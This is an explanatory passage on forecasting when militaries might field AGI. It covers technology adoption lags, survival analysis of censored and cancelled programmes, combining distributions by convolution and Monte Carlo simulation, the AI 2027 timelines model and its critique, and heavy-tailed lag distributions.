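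Electricity is only one technology, and the 70 years depend on where one decides that electrification ended. A broader set of cases comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. These are lags for whole economies, many of them poor, so 45 years is a bad estimate for a rich country's armed forces. The decline matters more, because it is a reason to expect AI to take less time than electricity did. (Any comparison of this kind has to allow for the fact that a technology invented 20 years before the data end cannot show a 40-year lag.)

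Armed forces also differ in how quickly they adopt new technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, attributes much of this difference to money and organisation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation spreads slowly and to few countries if each unit is expensive and using it forces an organisation to change how it works. Aircraft carriers meet both conditions. A chatbot account is cheap and changes little at first, so the theory fits the rush of users to GenAI.mil. Letting an AI system plan a campaign might cost little more, but it would change how headquarters staffs are organised and the careers of their officers. The theory implies that this would take much longer, and that some armed forces would do it far sooner than others.

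Ding and Dafoe accept that money and organisation affect particular innovations, but for a general-purpose technology they put more weight on civilian industry. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in battle, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on this. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe contrast their view with the possibility, raised by Horowitz in 2018, that commercially driven AI might spread quickly to many armed forces and narrow the gap between the United States and China.

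Direct evidence of China's speed is scarce, because China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's assessment. China's 2019 defence white paper set the goals of basically completing military modernisation by 2035 and having world-class forces by mid-century. Those are targets, like the Pentagon's 30 days, but much vaguer. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The contracts show that China was buying military AI by then, but not when units could use it.

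China's large civilian AI industry is the kind of advantage that Ding and Dafoe consider decisive, but the United States limits China's access to advanced chips. A planner could reasonably start with the American distribution and widen it in both directions.

### Counting unfinished programmes

Any sample of recent programmes includes some that are still running. Their total duration is unknown, but it must be longer than the time they have already taken. Statisticians call these *censored* cases.

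In an invented example of five programmes, three fielded their systems after 3, 5 and 8 years, and two are still unfinished after 6 and 10 years. Dropping the unfinished programmes gives a median of 5 years. This is too low because slow programmes are the most likely to be unfinished, so dropping them removes mostly long durations. Counting both as finished today gives a median of 6 years, which is still too low because they will take longer than 6 and 10 years.

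The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, a standard method in medical research, uses the partial information from unfinished programmes. It tracks the share of programmes that have not yet fielded anything. Whenever a programme finishes, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of programmes still under observation that did not finish at that moment.

| Year | Programmes under observation | Programmes that field in that year | Share not yet fielded |
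|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

Only two programmes remain under observation in year 8, because the one that is unfinished after 6 years is not tracked beyond that point. The share that has fielded rises from 40% to 70% that year, so the median is 8 years.

Another way to see why the answer changes is to start by giving each of the five programmes 20% of the probability. The programme observed for 6 years must take longer than that to adopt, so we split its 20% equally between the two programmes with longer records, at 8 and 10 years, which gives each of them 30%. The probabilities of adoption are then 20% at year 3, 20% at year 5, 30% at year 8, and 30% at some unknown time after year 10.

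The data don't show how that last 30% is spread, so a planner has to choose the shape of the tail, and the choice can change a combined forecast considerably. Five programmes are also too few to support a precise median. Without the programme that took 8 years, the estimate would fall back to 5.

The method also assumes that unfinished programmes have the same prospects as others that lasted as long. That may be false if, for instance, the unfinished ones are newer and more complicated. In GAO's assessment, the 17 major programmes with a planned date are expected to take 17 months longer on average than the 43 that have delivered, and their plans are probably optimistic. These two averages are not enough for a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which needs every programme's start date and, for each unfinished one, the time elapsed so far rather than the planned date.

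### Cancelled programmes

Treating a cancelled programme as a censored case, because both lack a completion date, assumes that it would eventually have delivered, like the programmes that kept going. Suppose the programme that was unfinished after 6 years was cancelled then. Its 20% should count as cancelled and not pass to the other two. The share that has fielded by year 8 is then 60%, compared with 70% before. Another 20% will never field, and the last 20% is still undecided. The median remains 8 years in this example, but percentiles above the 80th are now undefined.

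Militaries can cancel programmes very late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Space Force terminated OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. In November 2025 the Navy, which had planned 20 Constellation-class frigates, stopped work on four of the six under contract. The Army received nearly 10,000 headsets in the first two versions of IVAS, which was supposed to show soldiers information over their view of the battlefield. Most will go into storage because they fell short of what soldiers needed. A record of deliveries would therefore wrongly show the programme as fielded.

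The Army's M-10 Booker and the Navy's hypersonic anti-ship missile were also cancelled. Including OCX and the frigate, GAO names four cancellations in an annual review of roughly a hundred programmes, or about 4%. One year is weak evidence, especially a year in which the Pentagon was reforming how it buys weapons. If a programme has a 4% chance of cancellation each year and needs 12 years, its chance of never delivering is 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%. If it needs 2 years, the chance is about 8%. The never-probability should therefore be higher for slow programmes than for quick ones.

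A force can still adopt a technology after cancelling a programme for it. The Army plans a successor to IVAS, the Navy wants a different frigate, and the Space Force will improve its existing GPS ground system. If an army cancels its first AGI programme after 7 years and its second succeeds in 6, the adoption lag is 13 years, so failed attempts mainly lengthen the lag. The never-probability that a planner needs is the chance that the force does not reach the stated scale by any route before the forecast's last year. It is lower than the cancellation rate of single programmes, perhaps much lower for a technology as useful as AGI.

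### Mixing fast and slow lags

The evidence shows lags of months for access to commercial models and a decade or more for major weapons. An average would describe neither, as with two conflicting AGI forecasts. A better choice is a *mixture*, a distribution that combines one set of probabilities for the fast case with another for the slow case, weighting each by the chance that it applies.

As an invented example, suppose a planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the capability needs only software on existing computers and a 40% chance that it needs new hardware. The planner thinks the lag is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 years for software, and equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 years for hardware. The planner also expects 5% of software efforts and 30% of hardware efforts never to succeed.

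| Lag | Cumulative probability if every effort succeeds | Cumulative probability with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 19% |
| 2 years | 40% | 38% |
| 3 years | 60% | 57% |
| 8 years | 73% | 66% |
| 12 years | 87% | 76% |
| 16 years | 100% | 85% |

The first software row in the last column is 60% × 95% ÷ 3 = 19%, and each hardware row adds 40% × 70% ÷ 3, or about 9%. The overall probability of never adopting is 60% × 5% + 40% × 30% = 15%. The median lag is 3 years in both columns. With failures included, there is no 90th percentile, because more than 10% of cases never reach adoption.

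The result depends heavily on the weight given to the software case. If its probability were 40% instead of 60%, the median would be 8 years even if every effort succeeded. The best way to set the weight is to specify what the force is supposed to be able to do. Cyber defence and staff planning are mostly software, and an AGI might do much of both, whereas a new undersea sensor is hardware. Even getting spare parts can be slow. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency says that some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the people who need them.

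"Software" is also a rough label. OCX was mostly software, yet the Space Force gave up on it after more time than the average major weapon takes. The fast group consists of finished commercial products that run on computers the Pentagon already has. A purpose-built battle management system should be grouped with hardware, at least until someone shows that AGI can write and test such systems quickly. If it can, the lag may depend on when AGI arrives and how capable it is by then.

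A mixture distribution suits capabilities that need either new software or new hardware, but many weapons need both. If work on both starts at once, the lag is the time the slower part takes, so software that takes 2 years and an aircraft that takes 12 give a lag of 12 years. If the designers cannot begin the aircraft until the software is finished, the lag is 14 years.

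## Adding the two distributions by hand and by simulation

In an invented example, AGI arrives in 2027, 2029, 2032, 2040 or 2060, and an army then takes 1, 3, 7, 15 or 40 years to field it. Each arrival date and each lag has a probability of 20%. The date and the lag are *independent*, so knowing when AGI arrived would not help predict the lag. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

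### The 25 possible fielding dates

Because the arrival date and the lag are independent, each of the 25 possible pairs has a probability of 20% × 20% = 4%.

| Arrival date | Lag 1 year | Lag 3 years | Lag 7 years | Lag 15 years | Lag 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 | 2067 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2044 | 2069 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2035 | 2039 | 2047 | 2072 |
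| 2040 | 2041 | 2043 | 2047 | 2055 | 2080 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2063 | 2067 | 2075 | 2100 |

The median fielding date is 2044, the 13th of these 25 dates in order. Adding the median lag of 7 years to the median arrival date of 2032 gives 2039, which is five years too early. Nine of the 25 dates are 2039 or earlier, so the chance of fielding by then is 36%.

Those nine dates are the ones for which the arrival date and the lag are both at or below their medians. The arrival date and the lag each have a 60% chance of that, and 60% × 60% = 36%. No other pair meets the 2039 date, because in this example a short lag never makes up for a late arrival, nor an early arrival for a long lag. The shortest lag is six years shorter than the median lag, but arrival in 2040 is eight years later than the median arrival. Similarly, the earliest arrival is five years earlier than the median, but the 15-year lag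 is eight years longer than the median.

If both distributions were symmetric, their medians would add. For example, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2026, 2029, 2032, 2035 or 2038, and the lag is equally likely to be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13 years, the medians are 2032 and 7 years, and the median fielding date is 2039. Real forecasts are rarely symmetric. AGI cannot arrive in the past and a lag cannot be shorter than zero, but both waits can be very long. Adding the medians will therefore usually give too early a date.

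The mean of the 25 fielding dates, 2050.8, does equal the mean arrival date, 2037.6, plus the mean lag, 13.2 years. Each row of the table averages its arrival date plus 13.2, so the average of all five rows is the mean arrival date plus 13.2. The means add even if the arrival date and the lag are not independent. But the mean is a poor planning date, since 15 of the 25 dates come before it.

Adding the two 10th percentiles and the two 90th percentiles also gives the wrong range for the fielding date. The sums are 2028 and 2100, but the true 10th and 90th percentiles are 2030 and 2075. The summed range is too wide because an early AGI arrival and a short adoption lag are unlikely to occur together, as are a late arrival and a long lag.

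### The same sum for continuous curves

Most published forecasts are smooth curves instead of five separate dates. Mathematicians call the calculation for adding two independent curves a *convolution*:

f_F(t) = ∫₀^∞ f_A(t − x) · f_L(x) dx

Here f_A, f_L and f_F are the probability densities of the arrival date, the lag and the fielding date. A density gives the probability per year around a given value. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible lag x by the probability that AGI arrived exactly x years before t, then adds up the results to give the probability of fielding at time t. In the table, for example, fielding in 2047 can follow arrival in 2032 and a 15-year lag, or arrival in 2040 and a 7-year lag, so its probability is 4% + 4% = 8%.

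Planners more often want the chance of fielding *by* a given year:

P(fielding by t) = ∫₀^∞ P(arrival by t − x) · f_L(x) dx

We can check this for 2039 by going through the five lags. AGI must arrive by 2038 if the lag is 1 year, by 2036 if it is 3 years, and by 2032 if it is 7 years. The chance of AGI arriving by each of these dates is 60%. For lags of 15 and 40 years, the chance is zero, because AGI would have had to arrive by 2024 and 1999. The average of 60%, 60%, 60%, 0% and 0% is 36%, as before. This version suits a spreadsheet because it uses the cumulative probabilities that AGI forecasters tend to publish and needs only one row per lag.

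A few pairs of distributions have a simple sum. Two bell curves, for instance, add up to another bell curve. But forecasters often describe durations with a *lognormal* distribution, a lopsided curve that becomes a bell curve after taking logarithms. The sum of two lognormals has no such simple form, so forecasters usually compute it numerically.

### Combining two chances of "never"

In the example so far, AGI always arrives and the army always fields it. Suppose instead that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving and that, if it does, the army has a 90% chance of eventually fielding it. The chance that the army ever fields AGI is then 80% × 90% = 72%. The remaining 28% consists of a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and an 8% chance that it arrives but the army never fields it. Adding 20% and 10% would give 30%, which is too high because the 10% applies only if AGI arrives.

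The 25 dates now apply only to that 72% of cases. The chance of fielding by 2039 falls from 36% to 72% × 36%, or about 26%. As with the expert panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall median is a later percentile of the conditional distribution, here about the 69th (50% / 72% = 69.4%). Seventeen of the 25 dates (68%) are 2061 or earlier and 18 (72%) are 2063 or earlier, so the overall median is 2063.

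Allowing for "never" moves the median by 19 years, even though both events are likely. The jump is this large because that part of the table has few dates, with only 2055 between 2047 and 2061. Percentiles above the 72nd have no date.

The result also depends on the forecast's last year. If the plan ends in 2070, the four dates after 2070 also count as "never", and the chance of fielding falls to 72% × 21/25, or about 60%. The expert panel's forecast has the same problem. Multiplying its 80% by 90% gives the chance that the army eventually fields an AGI that arrived before 2100, and some of those fielding dates will be in the next century.

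### Monte Carlo simulation

A *Monte Carlo simulation* replaces the integral with many random trials. The steps below are for the example with both chances of "never".

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.80, AGI does not arrive. Record "never" and start the next trial.
2. Draw a second random number and take the arrival date at which the cumulative probability first reaches it. For example, 0.47 gives 2032, because the cumulative probability is 40% at 2029 and 60% at 2032.
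3. Draw a third random number. If it is above 0.90, the army never adopts. Record "never" and start the next trial.
4. Draw a fourth random number and use it to pick a lag in the same way. Add the lag to the arrival date and record the result. A draw of 0.91 gives 40 years, so this trial ends in 2072.
5. Repeat until there are, say, 10,000 results.
6. Sort the results, with every "never" after the latest date. The median is the middle result. The chance of fielding by a given year is the number of results up to that year, divided by 10,000.

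The last division is easy to get wrong because spreadsheets normally ignore blank cells when calculating a median. If an analyst leaves the cell blank when the answer is "never", the median will come out at about 2044 instead of 2063.

Simulation is unnecessary for 25 sums, but it is useful when the lag itself has several parts, such as a first programme that may be cancelled and a second that starts two years later. Each complication adds a step to the trial but could make the integral very hard to write down. Simulation also makes it easy to let the lag in step 4 depend on the arrival date in step 2.

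The price is *sampling error*, the difference between the simulated answer and the exact one that comes from using a limited number of random draws. If the true probability is p and there are N draws, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), and about 95% of simulations will give an answer within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a true probability of 36%, the margins are:

| Number of draws | 95% margin, in percentage points |
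|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The error is largest for a probability of 50%, where about 9,600 draws are enough for a margin of one percentage point, so 10,000 is a sensible default. Rare outcomes need more draws. If the true chance is 1%, 10,000 draws will typically give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%, which may be too rough if the outcome is disastrous.

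A simulated median has an error too. With 1,000 draws, it will usually fall between the true 47th and 53rd percentiles, which in the original example, without "never", are 2043 and 2047. With 10,000 draws, the range narrows to the 49th and 51st percentiles, both of which are 2044.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the same method to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, for the scenario *AI 2027*. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The calculation doesn't involve armies, but a planner could easily make the same mistakes.

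They published two models. The simpler one extended a trend in AI systems' *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The other, which Lifland trusted more, started from the date when AI would match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close seven gaps between doing well on those tasks and doing the real job. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated these times. The table gives the medians in months, each with a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

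| What AI still has to learn or achieve | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
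| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Each milestone includes everything in the one before it, so the gaps can be added without counting any month twice. The medians in Lifland's column add up to 42.5 months, but the median of the total should be longer, as in the army example, because nearly all the gaps have lognormal distributions with long right tails. For instance, Lifland's median for working without feedback is 6 months, while a lognormal distribution with his range has a mean of about 21 months.

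These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation converts them into calendar time by letting AI speed up its own development as it crosses the gaps. It then subtracts a month or so because companies have better models internally than they release.

Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7 because they reasoned that if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. In each run, the program draws a set of correlated random numbers and uses them to choose a percentile for each gap. A run with one very long gap therefore tends to have several, which makes very short and very long totals more common than if the gaps were independent.

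Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports a median of January 2032 from the same method. Both forecasts used the same range for the starting date, so most of the three-year difference presumably comes from the gaps. Several of the gap estimates were guesses about systems that did not exist yet, so there was little evidence to settle which forecast was right.

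### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models. It mainly criticized the assumed growth of time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in their median estimate, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, so the horizon a superhuman coder needs has little effect on the predicted arrival date.

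The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve and says the forecasters should have given it more weight. It argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. That seems right if such an AI will ever exist, but it is a much weaker reason to choose 10% or to start the acceleration in 2025, and both choices affect the date.

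Other criticisms concerned the link between the evidence and the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the required level in 2026. The simulation instead drew the date from each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader who saw the fitted curve could easily overestimate how much the result depended on it. The AI Futures Project accepts that there were problems with how the model combined these pieces.

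Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it would reproduce AI's past progress, and it did poorly. The forecasters traced most of the trouble to a bug in how the program calculated the speed-up from AI doing AI research. With the bug fixed, the fit to the past was much better for the accelerating curve, though worse for the exponential one. They admit that they had not run this test before publication and that the good fit was luck. A planner could run a similar test with little effort by checking what a lag distribution would have predicted for a technology that the army has already adopted.

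Fixing the bug alone moved the median of the simpler model by nine months. Lifland's median in that model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the forecasters made all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of their own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Titotal concluded that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support, and should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. A forecast that spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years and one that gives some weight to AI executives who expect it within a few years are both extremely uncertain,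 but they would lead to very different plans. The reply is a persuasive defence of making models, but it does not show that anyone should have trusted the 55%.

Later events have not clearly favoured the corrected model. By November 2026 the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a closely related milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The faulty original might therefore be closer to the truth than the corrected model, if several of its errors cancelled out.

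### One run with every input at its median

Running a simulation once with a best guess for each input takes less work than running it thousands of times. But the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that a single run with every parameter at its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many runs.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a successor to the *AI 2027* models, shows how far a single run with median parameters can be from the median of the simulations. In the original version of the simpler model, the simulations had a median of August 2027. A single run with median parameters gives January 2027 (seven months too early) if growth is faster than exponential and September 2028 (13 months too late) if it is exponential. Both cases have to be run because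 the shape of the growth curve is a choice between alternatives and has no median. Since the error can go in either direction, there is no standard correction to apply.

Newspapers had this problem when they covered the successor model. Its website displayed a single run with Lifland's median parameters by default. Several newspapers compared the date from that run with 2027, which had been the earlier model's mode, the single most likely year. In a distribution with a long right tail, the mode usually comes before the median. Lifland's original mode in the simpler model, for example, was 2026, over a year before its median. Comparing these different statistics made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was.

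### Testing the inputs

More draws would not have exposed the bug in the *AI 2027* model, because the bug affected every run. They would only have estimated the wrong median more precisely. Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each change to the model in May 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic caution that effects of a month or two on the median are within the noise, but the bug's effect was nine months.

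An analyst can check how much a wrong input would matter by running a *sensitivity test*, which means changing one input at a time and seeing how far the answer moves. The table shows this for the army example. The first row assumes no chance of "never", and each later row changes one of its inputs.

| Change | Median fielding date | Chance of fielding by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2044 | 36% |
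| Arrival in 2027, 2029 or 2032 has 90% of the probability | 2039 | 54% |
| Arrival in 2040 or 2060 has 70% of the probability | 2055 | 18% |
| Every lag is three years longer | 2047 | 32% |
| 80% chance of arrival, 90% chance of adoption | 2063 | 26% |

(In the second and third rows, the dates within each group remain equally likely.) The chance of fielding by 2039 ranges from 18% to 54%, depending on how much weight the planner gives to early arrival. That 36-point range is far larger than the sampling error, which is less than one point for 10,000 draws. Forgetting three years of paperwork before the programme starts matters much less. Moving the middle arrival date from 2032 to 2036 doesn't change the median fielding date, although a planner would be most likely to argue about the arrival date because it is the median of its distribution.

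Real models can be just as sensitive to their inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of running three sets of inputs through one model of transformative AI built by Epoch, a research group. Epoch's own inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036, those from a panel of experts gave 2052, and those from superforecasters gave 2065. Epoch assumed that spending on AI training would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters put the growth at 6% to 11%. The inputs are from around 2023, so the medians themselves are of little use now.

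Changing several inputs at once makes it hard to tell which mattered. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. The group had also added new data, and its summary does not separate the effects of these changes.

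A simpler model from the group's August update is small enough to check by hand. It uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

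| Input changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |

The alternative values all come from the same update. The 3.5 months is a rate based on surveys of Anthropic's employees, 32 is the median requirement in the group's full model, and 1.2 is the top of the range that METR found in a study of programmers, which METR thinks is too low. Changing today's uplift changes the result most, and researchers could measure that uplift better now. A sensitivity test is most useful for finding inputs like this, where better data would narrow the forecast the most.

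Such tests cover only what is in the model, so Lifland adjusts for the rest by judgement. In December 2025 he moved the successor model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

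## What a long tail of slow adoption does to the forecast

In the army example, the longest lag is 40 years, with a probability of 20%. Armed forces took roughly 70 years to adopt electricity widely, so 40 isn't absurd, but nobody could show that it is a better estimate than 30 or 60. How much the choice matters depends on which statistic the planner uses.

### Spread, skew and heavy tails

A "long tail" of adoption can mean any of three things. The possible lags may have a wide *spread*, meaning they are far apart. They may be *skewed*, meaning the long lags lie much further from the median than the short ones. Or they may have a *heavy tail*, which concerns only the very longest lags. A wide bell curve has spread but no skew, and an exponential distribution is skewed but doesn't have a heavy tail.

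The table keeps the five arrival dates from the army example and changes only the lags. The median lag is 7 years in every row.

| Lags (years) | Median fielding date | Mean | 90th percentile | Last date | Chance of fielding by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2039 | 2044.6 | 2067 | 2069 | 24% |
| 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | 2041 | 2044.6 | 2067 | 2073 | 24% |
| 1, 3, 7, 15, 40 | 2044 | 2050.8 | 2075 | 2100 | 28% |
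| 1, 3, 7, 15, 400 | 2044 | 2122.8 | 2432 | 2460 | 28% |

The lags in the second row have more spread than those in the first, but no skew. The median fielding date still moves by two years, because the arrival dates are skewed. The third row uses the original lags, which are also skewed, and this moves the median to 2044.

They also raise the chance of fielding by 2035 from 24% to 28%. If AGI arrives in 2032, an army with a lag of at least five years can't field it before 2037, but one with a lag of one or three years fields it in 2033 or 2035. A planner who becomes less sure about the lag may therefore have to prepare for earlier fielding as well as later.

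Raising the longest lag from 40 years to 400 leaves the median at 2044 but moves the mean 72 years later. A 40-year lag cannot lead to fielding before 2067, so the chance of fielding by any earlier year is the same in both rows. The median is 2044 for any longest lag of 17 years or more, so a planner estimating the median needs to know how likely a lag of at least 17 years is, but not how much longer it might be. The mean, the last date and the highest percentiles do depend on that extra length.

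### Lognormal and Pareto lags

Strictly speaking, none of those rows has a heavy tail, since each has a longest possible lag. Smooth curves have no such limit. A lognormal lag with a median of 7 years can be written as

L = 7 × e^(σZ),

where Z follows a standard bell curve and σ is the *log-spread*, the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm. The 90th percentile is 7 × e^(1.28σ) and the mean is 7 × e^(σ²/2). Raising σ therefore stretches the long lags and shortens the short ones, while the median stays at 7.

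A *Pareto* distribution has a minimum m and an exponent a, and

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a for any x above m.

This is a *power law*. With an exponent of 1, doubling the length of a lag halves the chance of exceeding it, however long the lag is. If the minimum lag is 3.5 years, the median is 7 years.

| Distribution of the lag | Median (years) | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
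| Lognormal, log-spread 0.5 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 7.9 |
| Exponential | 7 | 23 | 47 | 10.1 |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1.0 | 7 | 25 | 72 | 11.5 |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1.5 | 7 | 48 | 229 | 21.6 |
| Pareto, exponent 1, minimum 3.5 | 7 | 35 | 350 | none |

The exponential and the lognormal with a log-spread of 1 are almost the same up to the 90th percentile but differ by 25 years at the 99th. An analyst with records of twenty programmes would struggle to distinguish them. The Pareto is lower than the widest lognormal at the 90th percentile and exceeds it only from about the 97th.

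The Pareto lag has no finite mean. Lags between 3.5 and 35 years contribute about 8 years to the average (3.5 × ln 10), and lags between 35 and 350 years contribute another 8. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if it is above 2. A simulation will still print a mean, since any finite set of draws has one, but the number depends mostly on the few longest draws. The longest of 10,000 draws will typically be tens of thousands of years.

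Combined with the five arrival dates, these lags give median fielding dates between about 2041 (log-spread 0.5) and 2045 (log-spread 1.5). Even the Pareto lag gives a median within that range.

Writers disagree about which of these tails to call heavy. *Here There Be Dragons* (2020), an article on cost estimation, compares triangular, normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions that share a 70th percentile, and classes the lognormal as thin-tailed, whereas mathematicians class it as heavy-tailed. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives the usual definition, that X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. The lognormal meets this definition even with a log-spread of 0.5, which puts its 99th percentile at less than half the exponential's. A planner can therefore learn little about the next fifty years from the word "heavy"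 alone, and a forecaster should give the percentiles too.

### Very late dates usually have one cause

Heavy tails also affect how a very late date comes about. Under the *principle of the single big jump*, a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is usually very large because one of them is very large. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, start from an identity for two waits, X and Y:

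P(X + Y > x) = P(X > x) + P(Y > x) − P(both > x) + P(neither > x, but X + Y > x)

The principle holds if the last two terms become negligible compared with P(X > x) as x grows, which leaves the chance that one wait exceeds x by itself.

Suppose both waits follow the Pareto distribution in the table. Their total exceeds 350 years with a probability of 2.09%, and at least one of them exceeds 350 years with a probability of 1.99%. A single wait is therefore longer than 350 years in about 95% of the cases where the total is. If both waits are instead exponential with a median of 7 years, a total above 58 years is equally rare. A single wait exceeds 58 years in only 29% of those cases, and in the rest two fairly long waits add up to more than 58 years.

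The army example resembles the Pareto case. Its nine latest fielding dates, from 2061 to 2100, all involve either arrival in 2060 or the 40-year lag, and only 2100 involves both. A planner preparing for very late fielding should therefore consider two separate scenarios, one in which AGI arrives very late and one in which it exists for decades while the army fails to use it.

The principle requires the tails to be *subexponential*. This class includes power laws, the lognormal and, as *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes, some versions of the Weibull distribution, another common curve for durations. The waits must also be independent, or at least not too strongly dependent. Foss and Richards point out that the principle fails if the two waits are always equal, because then one is never long without the other.

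It also describes a limit that real forecasts may never get near. For two lognormal waits with a log-spread of 0.5, even a total so long that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring usually comes from two moderately long waits.

If one wait has a much lighter tail than the other, the heavier tail determines the far end of the sum. Foss and Richards add that this is true however strongly the two waits depend on each other, provided the lighter tail is light enough. This can mislead anyone who uses fitted curves. The gamma distributions that AI Impacts fitted to its survey answers have light tails. If a planner adds a lognormal lag to one of them, slow adoption will account for nearly all the extremely late fielding dates, but only because of the curves the analysts chose. The respondents may have been just as unsure about very late arrival.

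### Evidence from real projects

The largest study of such tails, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), is mainly about money. It covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The ratio of actual to estimated cost, available for 4,677 of them, had a median of 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. In the worst case, a project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

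Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, a power law fitted the costs clearly better than a lognormal. The published exponent of 2.3 describes the probability density. The Pareto formula above uses the exponent for the chance of *exceeding* a value, which is one lower, at 1.3. With that exponent, about 5% of these projects cost at least 20 times their estimate.

Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays, though, because a project can spend ten times its budget by hiring more people without taking ten times as long. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual schedules for 962 projects, and the tail was much thinner than for cost. A power law again fitted best, with a density exponent of 3.3, or 2.3 in the Pareto formula. Among projects that ran more than 8% late, only about 0.5% would take more than 10.8 times as long as planned. This distribution has a finite mean and variance.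 An earlier study they cite covered 106 software projects at one company. The average project took twice as long as planned, and the ratios of actual to planned time followed a lognormal distribution.

An overrun ratio also differs from an adoption lag. A two-month project that takes 20 months is an extreme overrun, but 20 months would be very quick for a military adoption. If every programme were planned to take five years, multiplying the ratios by five would turn them into durations in years and leave the exponent unchanged. Real plans vary in length, which adds more spread to the durations.

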